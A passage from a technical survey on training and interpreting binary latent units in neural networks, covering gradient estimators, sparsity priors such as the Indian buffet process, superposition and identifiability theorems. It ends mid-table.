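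REBAR combines two of these approaches by using the softened model to build a baseline for the score-function estimator, which removes much of the noise without adding bias. On the toy loss above, the unbiased methods found the right answer, while the relaxation settled on a unit that still turned on at random. Lowering the temperature fixed the problem in that case.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

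Recent work has focused on the straight-line assumption. If the slope at one end is misleading, an obvious improvement is to average the slopes at both ends. In the worked example, this gives (−2 + 0) / 2 = −1, which is exactly right. The average is also exact for the toy loss in *REBAR* and any other quadratic.

*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (Walker, Khajehnejad and Razi, 2025) shows how to get this average from a single draw. The method multiplies the straight-through estimate by 0.5 divided by the probability of the value drawn. In the example, an "off" draw then contributes −2 × 0.5/0.55 = −1.82, and since it happens 55% of the time, the average is −1. With sparse codes, however, the noise returns, because if a unit is on in 1% of draws, each of those draws gets a weight of 50. Walker and colleagues find that, under their assumptions,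 the weights used by plain straight-through fall within both the low-bias and low-variance ranges, which may be why it has stayed in use for so long. Also, when the units feed into a deep decoder, the loss is rarely quadratic in them, so weighting the on and off values equally gives only an approximation.

An earlier estimator, ReinMax, makes the same two-ended correction for units that choose among several options. Wang and Bui (2026) found in *Beyond ReinMax* that its estimates were much noisier than straight-through's, with a standard deviation of 7.4 against 2.7 in a small model. They designed two variants that are less noisy but slightly more biased. With thirty ten-way units encoding handwritten digits, the test loss was 136.5 for straight-through, 100.8 for ReinMax and 100.5 for the better variant. Correcting the bias produced most of the improvement, and reducing the noise added little.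 They argue that a simple average of the two ends is about the best computationally practical correction that uses only those ends.

*GradInf* (2026) puts leave-one-out, straight-through and several other estimators into one mathematical framework. In this framework, straight-through starts from an exact description of the problem, and a later approximation introduces its bias. The framework is useful mainly for designing new estimators.

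### Common training failures

Some units stop firing altogether. Bengio and colleagues worried about this for a related kind of unit that receives a gradient only while it is active. Active units can drift by chance into being off for nearly every input, and then they hardly ever get a gradient that could turn them on again. On-off units trained with the sigmoid's slope have a similar problem. If the worked example started at *a* = −8, the sigmoid version would need about 7,500 updates to turn the unit on, compared with about 20 for the identity version. The decoder's weights for a dead unit don't change either, because each update is multiplied by the unit's output, which is 0. If someone later turns the unit on, its effect will come from the random starting weights. Bengio and colleagues suggest tracking each unit's firing rate and raising its pre-activation whenever the rate falls below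 a target. This keeps the unit in use but doesn't give it any particular meaning.

A network can also learn to use only a few of its available codes. *Discrete Autoencoders for Sequence Models* (Kaiser and Bengio, 2018) compresses text into symbols, each with 65,536 possible values. When the symbols were trained with Gumbel-softmax, many runs used only a small portion of the possible values. Even after ten tuning runs and an added penalty to encourage variety, only 12% of the code's capacity helped a language model predict words. Kaiser and Bengio's own method reached 55%. It wrote each symbol as 16 bits and gave the decoder the actual bits half the time and softened values the other half. They acknowledge that the Gumbel-softmax results depended heavily on tuning, so the gap may partly reflect how much effort each method received.

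The third failure is that a unit trained with soft values can do worse once it is forced to be on or off. With the toy loss (*x* − 0.45)², a soft unit can hold the value 0.45 and reach a training loss of 0, but rounding the unit to 0 raises the loss to 0.2025. Bengio and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they penalised units for straying from an average activity of 10%. They wanted each unit to be clearly on for a tenth of inputs, but some kinds of unit stayed near 0.1 for every input. A threshold of 0.5 would have switched nearly all of these off, so the researchers had to tune the threshold after training. The straight-through units behaved better.

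Networks built from logic gates such as AND and OR have the same difficulty. During training, each position holds a weighted mixture of sixteen possible gates, but only one is kept afterwards. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes sampling a single gate at each position during training, so that the network trains in the form it will run in. Even a perfect match between the two forms would leave the problem raised in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026), that picking the likeliest gate at each position may not give the best network overall because the choices affect one another.

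### Whether better estimators make units readable

Units can be unreadable even when training works well, so a better gradient estimator may not fix them. In the coloured-shapes example, codes A and B have the same loss if the decoder can compute XOR, so even the exact gradient does not favour code A, the readable one. Which code the network learns will depend on its random starting weights and on what its encoder and decoder can easily compute.

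An interaction between units is not enough to bias the straight-through estimator. Walker and colleagues cite a result that the estimator has no bias when the loss is linear in each unit with the others held fixed, and XOR can be written in that form, as *u* + *v* − 2*uv*. This weakens the guess that the estimator, because it assumes linearity, steers networks away from interactions and so favours readable codes by accident.

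There is little direct evidence on whether trained on-off units stand for interpretable features. Jang and colleagues, Tucker and colleagues, and Wang and Bui judged their estimators by loss, bias or variance, not by whether anyone could label the units. Kaiser and Bengio came closest to a test, using one training method with two encoders. The first could draw on a wide stretch of text for each symbol. When they copied one symbol into a second position, the output repeated the phrase "EUR 50.00 per night", but after they changed an earlier symbol, the repeated phrase was about suites instead. The second encoder built each symbol from exactly eight characters. It used less of the code's capacity (35% compared with 59%), yet a fixed symbol produced the word "gallery" in several different contexts. Compression also differed, at 32-fold for the first encoder and 8-fold for the second, so the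 change of encoder may not fully explain the result. Each symbol was 16 bits long, so the result doesn't show that any single bit had a stable meaning.

Chung and colleagues trained an interpretable single unit with the ordinary straight-through estimator. Their text model has an on-off unit that decides when to pass a summary up to the next layer and start afresh. The model was given no labels for word boundaries, but the unit tended to come on at or just after spaces. It also came on inside some words, for example between "tele" and "phone". The unit's meaning more likely comes from the job the design gave it, for which spaces are a natural cue, than from the estimator.

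A bad estimator can still produce units that don't stand for any feature. The toy unit stuck at 45% comes on at random, so it cannot track a feature, and a dead unit has nothing to label. Better estimators can prevent some of these failures, but they don't make training favor code A over code B.

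## Making binary codes sparse, and what sparsity costs

Better gradients don't make a code more likely to be readable, so researchers often also require that only a few units be on at a time. They hope a unit that rarely comes on will do so for a single reason. But "few units at a time" can mean two things, and a code can satisfy one without the other.

### Few units per input, or a low rate for every unit

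Suppose a code has 128 units and exactly four are on for every input. The average firing rate is 4/128, or about 3%, but individual units can have very different rates. Each unit might be on for about 3% of inputs, or one unit might always be on while the other three vary among the remaining 127. An always-on unit gives no information about which input is present. A unit that is on for 90% of inputs is nearly as poor a candidate for an interpretable feature, because few properties worth naming are that common. Some binary codes for language models contain units that fire on most tokens.

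A code can also look sparse because most of its units are dead. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) therefore reserves the term "sparse distributed" for codes in which every unit turns on for some inputs but very few units turn on for any one input.

### Penalties and hard limits

The most common penalty, L1, adds the sum of the units' absolute values, multiplied by a constant λ, to the loss. For on-off units, this sum is the number of units that are on, so each of them adds λ to the loss. With λ = 0.1, switching a unit on lowers the total loss only if it lowers the reconstruction loss by more than 0.1.

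For continuous units, the same penalty also shrinks the values of active units. If a unit's correct value is 1 and λ is 0.4, the total loss at value *s* is (1 − *s*)² + 0.4*s*, which is lowest at *s* = 0.8. Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, object that one setting controls both how many units are active and how far the active ones shrink. On-off units don't shrink, because an active unit's value is always 1.

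L1 penalizes the two 128-unit codes above equally, since both have four units on, but a penalty on each unit's average activity can treat them differently. For example, the sum of the squared firing rates is 0.125 for the even code and 1.07 for the code with the always-on unit. Arpit and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the data and errors, that a strong enough penalty of this general kind keeps lowering the units' average pre-activation. The binary autoencoder described in the section on language models uses an entropy-based penalty instead.

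A hard limit, usually called top-*k*, keeps on the *k* units with the largest pre-activations for each input and turns off the rest. This fixes the number of active units, so there is no sparsity penalty to tune. However, it doesn't control which units stay on, so the same unit can be on for every input.

### The Indian buffet process

A prior is a probability distribution over codes, chosen before training. Training then penalises codes that are improbable under the prior. *The Indian Buffet Process* (Griffiths and Ghahramani, 2011) reviews a prior of that name for on-off codes with no fixed number of units.

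Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich (2006), in *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models*, explain the name with a story in which customers stand for data points and dishes stand for units. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, α on average. The *i*th customer takes each dish that *m* earlier customers have tried with probability *m*/*i*, then tries α/*i* new dishes on average. Popular dishes therefore become more popular, but there are always new ones to try. Every customer takes α dishes on average.

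An equivalent description gives each unit an explicit firing rate. *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures* (2013) credits it to Teh, Görür and Ghahramani. It has three steps:

*v*ₖ ~ Beta(α, 1)

πₖ = *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₖ

*z*ₖ ~ Bernoulli(πₖ)

The first step draws a fraction *v*ₖ between 0 and 1 for each unit *k*, with an average of α/(α + 1). The second multiplies the fractions *v*₁ to *v*ₖ to get unit *k*'s firing rate πₖ, like repeatedly breaking a stick and keeping the fraction *v*ₖ of what remains. All data points share these rates. The third step turns unit *k* on with probability πₖ, separately for each data point.

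With α = 10, each fraction averages 10/11, so the expected rate of unit *k* is (10/11)ᵏ. These rates add up to

(10/11) / (1 − 10/11) = 10

so an average of ten units are on, however many units the model has available. The table shows how quickly the rates fall. It also gives the extra penalty for having a unit on instead of off, log((1 − πₖ)/πₖ), if each rate equals its expected value. The penalty is in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

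| Unit | Expected firing rate | Extra penalty for being on, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | −2.3 |
| 5 | 0.621 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0.386 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.149 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 0.009 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 0.00007 | 9.5 |

The first seven units have expected rates above one half, so the prior penalises them for being off. The prior therefore limits how many units are on for each input, but it does not limit the firing rate of every unit.

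In this version, α also determines how many different units a dataset uses. For 100 data points and α = 10, the expected total is about 52. Ghahramani and colleagues add a second parameter, β, to control the total separately. The expected total falls to about 20 heavily shared units when β is 0.2, and rises to about 157 units that fire more rarely when β is 5. Each data point still has ten active units on average.

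### What the prior did in a trained network

Singh, Ling and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Structured Variational Autoencoders for the Beta-Bernoulli Process*, trained networks with this prior on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and characters (Omniglot). They set α to 10 and limited the infinite list of units to the first 100, which loses almost nothing because the rates at which the omitted units are expected to be on add up to less than 0.001.

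Computing exactly which units and firing rates best fit the images is infeasible, so the researchers compared two approximations. The older mean-field method treats the firing rates and the on-off states as independent, so the rates don't affect the reconstructed image and in practice drift back to the prior's values. The structured method draws the shared rates first and then sets each image's units based on them, so the rates have to fit the data.

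They trained each version with a score-function estimator and with Gumbel-softmax. The scores estimate, in nats, how improbable the model makes new images, so lower is better:

| Method | MNIST | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field, score function | 104.5 | 134.5 |
| Mean-field, Gumbel-softmax | 96.4 | 129.5 |
| Structured, score function | 96.2 | 124.5 |
| Structured, Gumbel-softmax | 86.5 | 113.0 |

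Both changes helped on both collections. The best evidence for interpretable units comes from a simpler model with a linear decoder, in which each unit adds a fixed picture to the output. After training on MNIST, many of these pictures looked like pen strokes. Others looked like noise, and many of those units never turned on. The frequently used units came early in the list, and later ones held more detail about individual digits.

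Neither model was as sparse as intended. The deep model used about 18 units per image, although the prior's average was 10 and the researchers had multiplied by 10,000 the penalty for moving the shared rates away from the prior. They concluded that the model was "not being regularized sufficiently by the IBP prior" and used more units to improve its reconstructions. They said that the linear model had not learned sparsity well either, and left better sparsity to future work.

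The penalties in the table above suggest why. At its expected rate, turning on unit 20 adds a penalty of only 1.7 nats, in a model whose total score is 86.5. A 2-nat improvement in the reconstruction would outweigh that penalty.

Singh and colleagues also generated 64-pixel images from five known features so that they could check the learned units directly. The mean-field model learned some features twice and others as negatives, which they call a recurring problem with this prior. If duplicate units split a feature's occurrences between them, each has low recall, and the feature can be hard to find. Switching on a negated unit removes the feature instead of adding it. The structured model's units looked better, but that model also used a different gradient estimator, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. An attempt to use this prior on Slavic sound change failed, as the section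 on sound change describes.

### On-off units with real-valued strengths

In the deep model, Singh and colleagues multiply each on-off unit by a real number that can differ for every image, so the code is not purely binary. An off unit contributes 0, but an on unit might contribute 0.3 to one image and −1.7 to another.

Spike-and-slab coding has the same structure. In the version by Goodfellow and colleagues, a binary spike determines whether a unit is active, and a real-valued slab determines how strongly. One parameter controls how often the unit comes on and others control its size when on, so the two can be adjusted separately, unlike with L1. Spike-and-slab coding also gives exact zeros. Units compete to explain each input, so if two represent similar patterns, usually only the better match stays active. In one trained model, the estimated probability that a unit was on was below 0.01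 in 99.7% of cases.

The real-valued strengths make flip tests harder to interpret. Switching a unit off is clear enough, but switching it on requires choosing a strength, and a positive strength might have the opposite effect to a negative one. The strengths can also hold information that the on-off pattern lacks. *BitSparse* (2026) gives a formula for the most information that sparse activations can hold when units are independent. Suppose each of 128 units is on for 1 input in 32, so that four are active on average. The on-off pattern then holds up to 25.7 bits. If each active unit also carries a 15-bit strength, the strengths add 60 bits, so most of the information is in the strengths.

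Gyawali, Knight and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Generative Model with Beta Bernoulli Process for Modeling and Learning Confounding Factors*, found a single on-off unit that tracked one feature in a model of this type. They added an artificial pacing signal to about half of a set of heart recordings. In every test case, recordings with the signal had 24 units on and those without it had 25, and the researchers traced the difference to one unit that was on when the signal was absent. In a second experiment, they coloured three quarters of a set of white digits red, green or blue. Coloured digits had 26 units on and white ones had 24, so the model used two units for a feature that a person would describe with one yes-no label. Turning off those units removed the colour.

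The constant counts are odd, because the recordings came from 39 patients whose hearts differed in many ways. One explanation is that nearly the same units stayed on for everyone and their strengths encoded the differences between patients. If so, the prior produced one interpretable on-off unit, but the rest of the code was continuous in practice.

### How much a sparse code can hold

Purely binary codes have no strengths to fall back on, so limiting the number of active units directly limits what the code can express. For 128 units:

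| Permitted codes | Patterns | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any pattern | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 |
| Exactly five on | 264,566,400 | 28.0 |
| Exactly four on | 10,668,000 | 23.3 |
| Exactly four on, including one that is always on | 333,375 | 18.3 |
| Exactly one on | 128 | 7 |

The third row gives the number of ways to choose four units from 128, which is (128 × 127 × 126 × 125) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of patterns. Requiring exactly four active units removes more than four fifths of the code's capacity. If one of those four is always on, the code loses another 5 bits.

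A reconstruction loss works against sparsity because allowing five active units instead of four gives the decoder about 25 times as many patterns, so it can distinguish inputs that previously shared a code. The extra patterns can lower the best possible reconstruction error but cannot raise it. Without a penalty, limit or prior, nothing in training favors using fewer units.

Adding units recovers some of the lost capacity, but slowly. With four units on, doubling the code to 256 units adds only 4 bits, and matching the full 128 bits would take about 9.5 billion units.

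In practice, sparsity can do much less harm than these figures suggest, because real data rarely need the full capacity. In *Bayesian Beta-Bernoulli Process Sparse Coding with Deep Neural Networks*, Mittal, Yang and colleagues (2023) used a related prior with a purely binary code for MNIST. They started with every unit off and repeatedly turned on the one that helped most until no unit helped, instead of training an encoder. Their reconstruction error was 82.16, against 81.55 for a Gumbel-softmax model. On a sparsity scale from 0 (fully dense) to 1 (fully sparse), their code scored 0.93 and the Gumbel-softmax code scored 0.40. In a code of 100 on-off units, those scores would mean about 3 and 41 units on, respectively.

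The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers scored the Gumbel-softmax model on its probabilities, which are rarely exactly zero. Still, a deep decoder can evidently reconstruct digits well from a sparse code. Mittal and colleagues changed both the prior and how they found codes, so it isn't clear which made the difference. They also didn't test whether single units tracked features of the digits.

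Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026), in *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*, compared layers with top-*k* limits to dense layers of the same width on 73 classification tasks. When the layer had at least twice as many units as the input had numbers, allowing up to 10% of units to be active lowered accuracy by no more than about 0.7 percentage points. Replacing the surviving values with 1s lowered it by less than another half point. With only 1% of units active, the loss was smaller in wider layers, as the counting argument suggests: 2.4 points in layers four times as wide as the input and 0.35 points in layers 256 times as wide.

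Those drops in accuracy are small partly because the task requires the code to carry little information. Choosing among ten classes takes at most 3.3 bits, whereas reconstructing an image also requires details such as slant and thickness. Even in classification, the drop can be larger. In an image classifier with several layers, keeping 3% of units active lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.5 points.

### Superposition

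A network may also have more features to represent than it has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks of continuous units can store the extra features as overlapping directions, a kind of distributed code. They call this superposition.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a network trained to store five features of differing importance in two units. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, in directions at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. "Sparse" here means that each feature is rare in the data, not that few units are on.

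The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the advantage with two independent features that share one unit. The unit's value is the first feature minus the second, so 1 means that only the first is present and −1 that only the second is. The decoder takes 0 to mean that neither is present, which is wrong only when both are. If each feature is present with probability *p*, the expected number of mistakes is 2*p*², because the decoder misses two features whenever both occur. A unit dedicated to the first feature misses the second whenever it occurs, so the expected number of mistakes is *p*.

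Sharing is therefore better when *p* is below one half. For features present 5% of the time, sharing makes 0.005 mistakes per input instead of 0.05. This improvement depends on the decoder treating positive and negative values separately. A linear decoder can recover only half of each feature's variation at any *p*, so a linear probe could easily underestimate how well the network has stored the feature.

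A 2026 experiment in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tested how sparse features must be before they share dimensions in a network. With as many dimensions as features, every feature had its own dimension at all seven levels of sparsity tested. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of features already shared dimensions when each feature was absent 30% of the time. With four or eight times as many features as dimensions, sharing began when each feature was absent about 60% of the time.

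A layer can store far more features than it has units if few occur together. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that the width needed to read features with a single linear map grows nearly with the square of the number present at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation needs a width roughly proportional to the number present. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the typical case as one with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than combinations of active features.

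The survey also covers a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, who argue that loss should fall in proportion to 1/width when features overlap heavily in a layer. They fitted an exponent of 0.91 to open-weight language models, close to the predicted 1. This is consistent with superposition in those models, but it doesn't show that overlap between features causes the loss.

Giving a network enough units doesn't guarantee that each feature gets its own. Shi and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which random initialization placed several features on one neuron, even though there were enough neurons for all of them. A sparsity penalty could then keep those features on the same neuron.

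### Sparse codes that are still unreadable

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network that learned a sparse code without single-feature units. The network had 50 neurons and 100 rarely active inputs, and its task was to output each positive input unchanged and replace each negative one with 0. When trained with the usual squared error, it handled half the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. When trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it handled all 100 about equally well.

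The second network gave each input a pattern of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to the patterns of 10 to 12 inputs. When the researchers moved one input's activation values onto the neurons of another input's pattern, the strongest output was always the second input, so the choice of neurons, rather than their exact values, identified the input. In a simplified version of the network, random patterns designed to overlap little worked nearly as well as the learned ones. The learned patterns were thus largely arbitrary, like the random handfuls in Földiák's example.

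Too strict a limit on how many units can be on at once can also make a readable code worse. If only one unit may be on, Olah's coloured shapes need the sixteen-unit local code, which has no unit for red.

A code can have the right number of active units without each unit standing for a single feature. In Olah's readable eight-unit code, the first four units mark the colour and the last four mark the shape, with colours and shapes each numbered from 0 to 3. In a scrambled version, the last four units mark the remainder when colour plus shape is divided by 4. The unit that marks shape 2 for objects of colour 0 then marks shape 1 for objects of colour 1.

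If all sixteen objects are equally common, both codes use the same sixteen patterns equally often. In each code, every object turns on two units, and every unit is on for a quarter of the objects. Any penalty, limit or prior that depends only on the code is therefore the same for both. A decoder that can do the subtraction recovers colour and shape from either code, but a linear decoder, like the one that produced the stroke-like units, can recover both features only from the readable code.

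## Why the data alone rarely fix which unit means what

The readable and scrambled colour-and-shape codes raise the wider question of identifiability, which is whether the data and the model's assumptions allow only one set of latent variables. No data can determine the order of the units, or whether a voicing unit should be on for voiced or voiceless sounds, but these two ambiguities are harmless. Lee and Gu (2025), in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*, therefore count two binary solutions as the same if they differ only by renaming units or reversing on and off.

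### The relabelling argument

Suppose an encoder *e* turns each input *x* into a code, and a decoder *d* turns the code into an output. Now choose a relabelling π, a rule that exchanges codes without ever merging two of them. A second network can apply π after the encoder and undo it before the decoder. Its output is

*d*(π⁻¹(π(*e*(*x*)))) = *d*(*e*(*x*))

which is the first network's output for every possible input. If training scores only the outputs, both networks get the same score, and more data will not separate them. One network may have readable units and the other may not.

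The argument assumes that the decoder is flexible enough to undo any relabelling and that the score depends only on the output. Limiting the decoder or adding a term to the score can rule out some relabellings. Labels add such a term directly, as the section on supervision describes.

Suppose three on-off units encode three independent features, each present half the time. The eight possible on-off patterns are equally common, so any of the 8! = 40,320 ways to relabel them keeps the units independent and fair (on half the time). Even a prior for independent, fair units fits all these relabellings equally well. Only 48 of them, or 1 in 840, keep one unit per feature, because there are six ways to order the units and eight ways to choose which state of each counts as on. With eight features, there are about 10⁵⁰⁷ relabellings, of which about 10 million keep one unit per feature.

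Sparsity helps by ruling out some relabellings. Suppose the three features are all on with the same probability, which is not one half, and training makes every unit fire at that rate. Two codes are then equally common only if they have the same number of units on. One code has no units on, three have one, three have two and one has all three, so 1! × 3! × 3! × 1! = 36 relabellings remain. Only the six that rename the units are readable, because reversing a unit would change its firing rate.

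| How often the three features occur | Relabellings that keep the code's distribution | Readable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time each | 40,320 | 48 (1 in 840) |
| Equally often, but not half the time | 36 | 6 (1 in 6) |
| 10%, 20% and 30% of the time | 1 | 1 |

One of the unreadable survivors in the middle row swaps the codes 110 and 101 and leaves the rest unchanged. If the features are *a*, *b* and *c*, unit 2 marks *b* when *a* is absent but *c* when *a* is present. Every input still has the same number of units on, so the swap doesn't change any sparsity penalty. If each feature occurs in a tenth of inputs, unit 2 has an F1 of 0.91 for *b*, and a person could easily label it "*b*". The mistake would show up only in inputs that contain *a*.

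The improvement to 1 in 6 occurs only in small codes. With eight equally rare features, about 10³¹⁸ relabellings survive, and only 40,320 of them are readable.

In the last row of the table, every code has a different probability, so no two can change places. This depends on the features being independent and on training enforcing the exact rates. Real features are often related. Nasal sounds, for instance, are nearly always voiced. The ambiguity also returns if even one feature occurs half the time, because combining it by XOR with any independent feature, as code B does, produces another fair and independent bit.

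### The impossibility theorem for continuous factors

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a result of this kind for continuous variables. If two or more independent factors have a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations preserve their joint distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere.

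A familiar example is rotation. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero, then so do (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2. Either pair could have generated the data, so a method that uses only the data cannot determine which one did.

The theorem does not apply directly to binary factors, because they have no density. The core of the argument still holds, as the counts show, but the problem is less severe. There are finitely many relabellings, and unequal firing rates can rule out all the harmful ones, whereas the continuous theorem holds for any independent factors with a density. Binary units also cannot be completely entangled. If changing an object's colour reversed every unit, and changing its shape did too, then a red circle and a blue square would share the same code, the reverse of the blue circle's.

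The theorem is about arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some models to naturally learn the right factors. This is plausible because real decoders are limited and learn some maps more easily than others.

Locatello and colleagues tested that hope on more than 12,000 models with continuous units. They applied six methods to seven image collections, with 50 random starts for each setting. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels. All the models had the same architecture, so any bias it had toward simple maps was too weak to produce readable units reliably.

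### Limits on the decoder that restore identifiability

A stronger limit on the decoder can rule out every unreadable relabelling. Suppose each on-off unit adds a fixed pattern to the output, and no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. To undo a relabelling, the decoder must compute each original bit as a constant plus a weighted sum of the new bits. A weighted sum that uses two or more bits takes at least three different values, but a bit has only two. Each original bit must therefore come from a single new bit, which leaves only the 48 readable relabellings out of 40,320.

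*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) analyses a more general version, in which the decoder adds up parts that each receive their own group of latent variables. Its experiments confirmed that additivity was crucial. However, the data must be additive too. Colour and shape are not additive, because a picture of a red square is not the sum of a picture of "red" and a picture of "square".

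Another approach limits which units can affect which parts of the data. In *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) rely on anchors, which are measurements that depend on only one latent variable. In a collection of texts, an anchor might be a word that occurs in only one topic. They prove that the latent variables are identifiable if each has at least two anchors that respond to it in the same way. Nobody has to know in advance which measurements are the anchors, and the latent variables may be correlated.

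One test used seven measurements generated from two correlated variables and gave the model five latent variables. The sparse model switched off the three it did not need and recovered both original variables, while an ordinary model recovered one fairly well and missed the other. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) strengthens the theorem by requiring the responses of two anchors to match only up to a constant multiple.

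These proofs assume that each measurement means the same thing in every example. That is true of a gene but not of a pixel, which may show an ear in one photograph and sky in the next. Moran and colleagues' theorem also concerns normally distributed variables, and it identifies each only up to a smooth change of scale.

### Theorems for binary latent variables

The closest results for on-off units come from statistics. *Deep Discrete Encoders* (Lee and Gu, 2025) studies models with several layers of binary variables, where each layer is smaller than the one below and only the bottom layer is visible. Each variable depends on a weighted sum of the variables in the layer above. Lee and Gu call a variable a pure child if it depends on only one variable in that layer. A pure child is the binary model's version of an anchor.

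The theorem assumes that the number of latent variables in each layer is known and that each latent variable has two pure children. Any two different patterns of a layer must also give different weighted sums to at least one further child. A third pure child for every latent variable is enough to meet this requirement. A condition on the signs of the weights determines which state is on. Under these conditions, the model is identifiable up to renaming the latent variables within each layer.

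A weaker version of the result does not require pure children, as long as the connections satisfy a matching condition, but it may fail for a negligible set of weights. The results also cover models in which units interact, so the effect of one identifiable unit can still depend on the others. Identifiability alone therefore does not guarantee a clean flip test.

In the causal paper cited at the start of this section, Lee and Gu replace pure children with a looser condition. For *K* latent variables, it requires two separate sets of *K* measurements. Each set must have an order in which the first measurement depends on one latent variable, and each later measurement depends on one new latent variable and possibly on those already introduced. Each latent variable must also affect at least one of the remaining measurements. For any two latent variables, each must affect at least one measurement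 that the other doesn't.

They also prove that, when the data are categories, each latent variable needs at least three measurements. Counting unknowns shows why two yes-no measurements are too few. An independent latent bit has one firing rate, and each measurement has two probabilities, one for each state of the bit. Two measurements therefore leave five unknowns, but their joint distribution is fixed by only three numbers. A third measurement brings both counts to seven.

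Code B is also the counterexample for the last condition. Two independent bits are each on 40% of the time, and every measurement that depends on the second also depends on the first. An alternative model that reverses the second bit whenever the first is on produces exactly the same data, but its bits are not independent.

A measurement that depended only on the second bit would rule out this alternative, but partly by assumption. In the relabelled model, that measurement would have both bits as parents but only two distributions across their four combinations. Lee and Gu require a different distribution for every combination, so the theorem also works by restricting the decoder.

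They tested the conditions in simulations with three latent bits and eight measurements, averaging over 300 trials. When the conditions held, the estimated number of wrong connections, out of 24 possible, fell from 1.90 with 1,000 examples to 1.48 with 10,000. When one latent bit had too few measurements, this number stayed at about 4. When there were too many connections, it fell from 4.62 to 3.01, but mistakes about how the latent bits influenced one another increased.

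The conditions can hold in real data. In students' answers to fraction-subtraction questions, the method found three bits that the researchers interpreted as skills: finding a common denominator, writing a whole number as a fraction, and subtracting whole numbers. The questions tested a few distinct skills, which is the kind of sparse structure the theorem requires.

*Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions on how the variables generate the data, discrete variables can be identified up to renaming even when continuous variables also shape the data.

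### Data from several environments

Comparing data sets can provide information that a single data set lacks. Suppose 30% of the objects in each of two collections are squares, but the share of red objects falls from 50% in the first to 10% in the second. Only the colour unit's firing rate changes in code A, while in code B the second unit's rate also falls, from 50% to 34%. Someone who knew that only one feature's frequency had changed could therefore reject code B.

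*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves a theorem of this type for continuous variables with a very flexible decoder. Each recovered variable may still mix the true variable with certain of its neighbours in the causal graph.

### When sparse autoencoders recover the true features

The decoder of a sparse autoencoder is already additive, since each active unit adds its own direction. But there are usually many more units than dimensions, so the directions can't be linearly independent and the simple argument for additive decoders fails. Theorists have recently studied when sparsity can make up for the lack of independence.

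*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery only for features so rare that practically no two occur together. In denser data, some features shrink or vanish. The three-bit example is similar. If two features never occur together, the 36 relabellings differ in practice only by renaming. The theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features at once, provided their number is limited and their directions are nearly at right angles. It covers cases with more features than dimensions and does not require knowing how many features there are.

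*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) considers activations that are exact sums of at most *K* directions from a larger set. Under its conditions, any smaller set that also reproduces every activation exactly must sometimes use at least 2*K* directions at once. The paper illustrates this with a vocabulary that has a single word for "tree by a sidewalk". Describing a tree on its own then takes that word plus a second word meaning "no sidewalk", which is no better than having separate words for trees and sidewalks.

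This theorem doesn't cover strictly on-off codes, because it requires the features' strengths to vary so richly that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices can contain them all. *K* on-off features have at most 2^*K* combinations, and a finite number of lines can pass through all of them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that codes are nearly identifiable when reconstruction error is low, features occur in varied combinations and the directions used together are sufficiently distinct, but it also requires strengths that spread over a continuous range. Two of the most relevant recent theorems therefore give no guarantee for on-off codes, although the additive example shows that some are identifiable.

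### Recovering known binary causes

Experiments with artificial data can check whether training finds the right units, because the researchers know what generated the data. Buhai, Halpern and colleagues (2020) did this with noisy-OR networks in *Empirical Study of the Benefits of Overparameterization in Learning Latent Variable Models*. In these models, each binary cause that is present has some probability of switching on each observation connected to it. If two causes are present and each fails with probability 0.1, an observation connected to both stays off with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, ignoring background noise.

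In their image data, eight causes correspond to eight shapes on a grid of 64 pixels, and each shape is present a quarter of the time. The plant data imitate real records of where North American species grow. The other three collections come from random connections. The researchers trained models with different numbers of latent units, 500 times each, and counted the runs that found all eight causes:

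| Data | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units | 128 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 29.6% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 75.6% |
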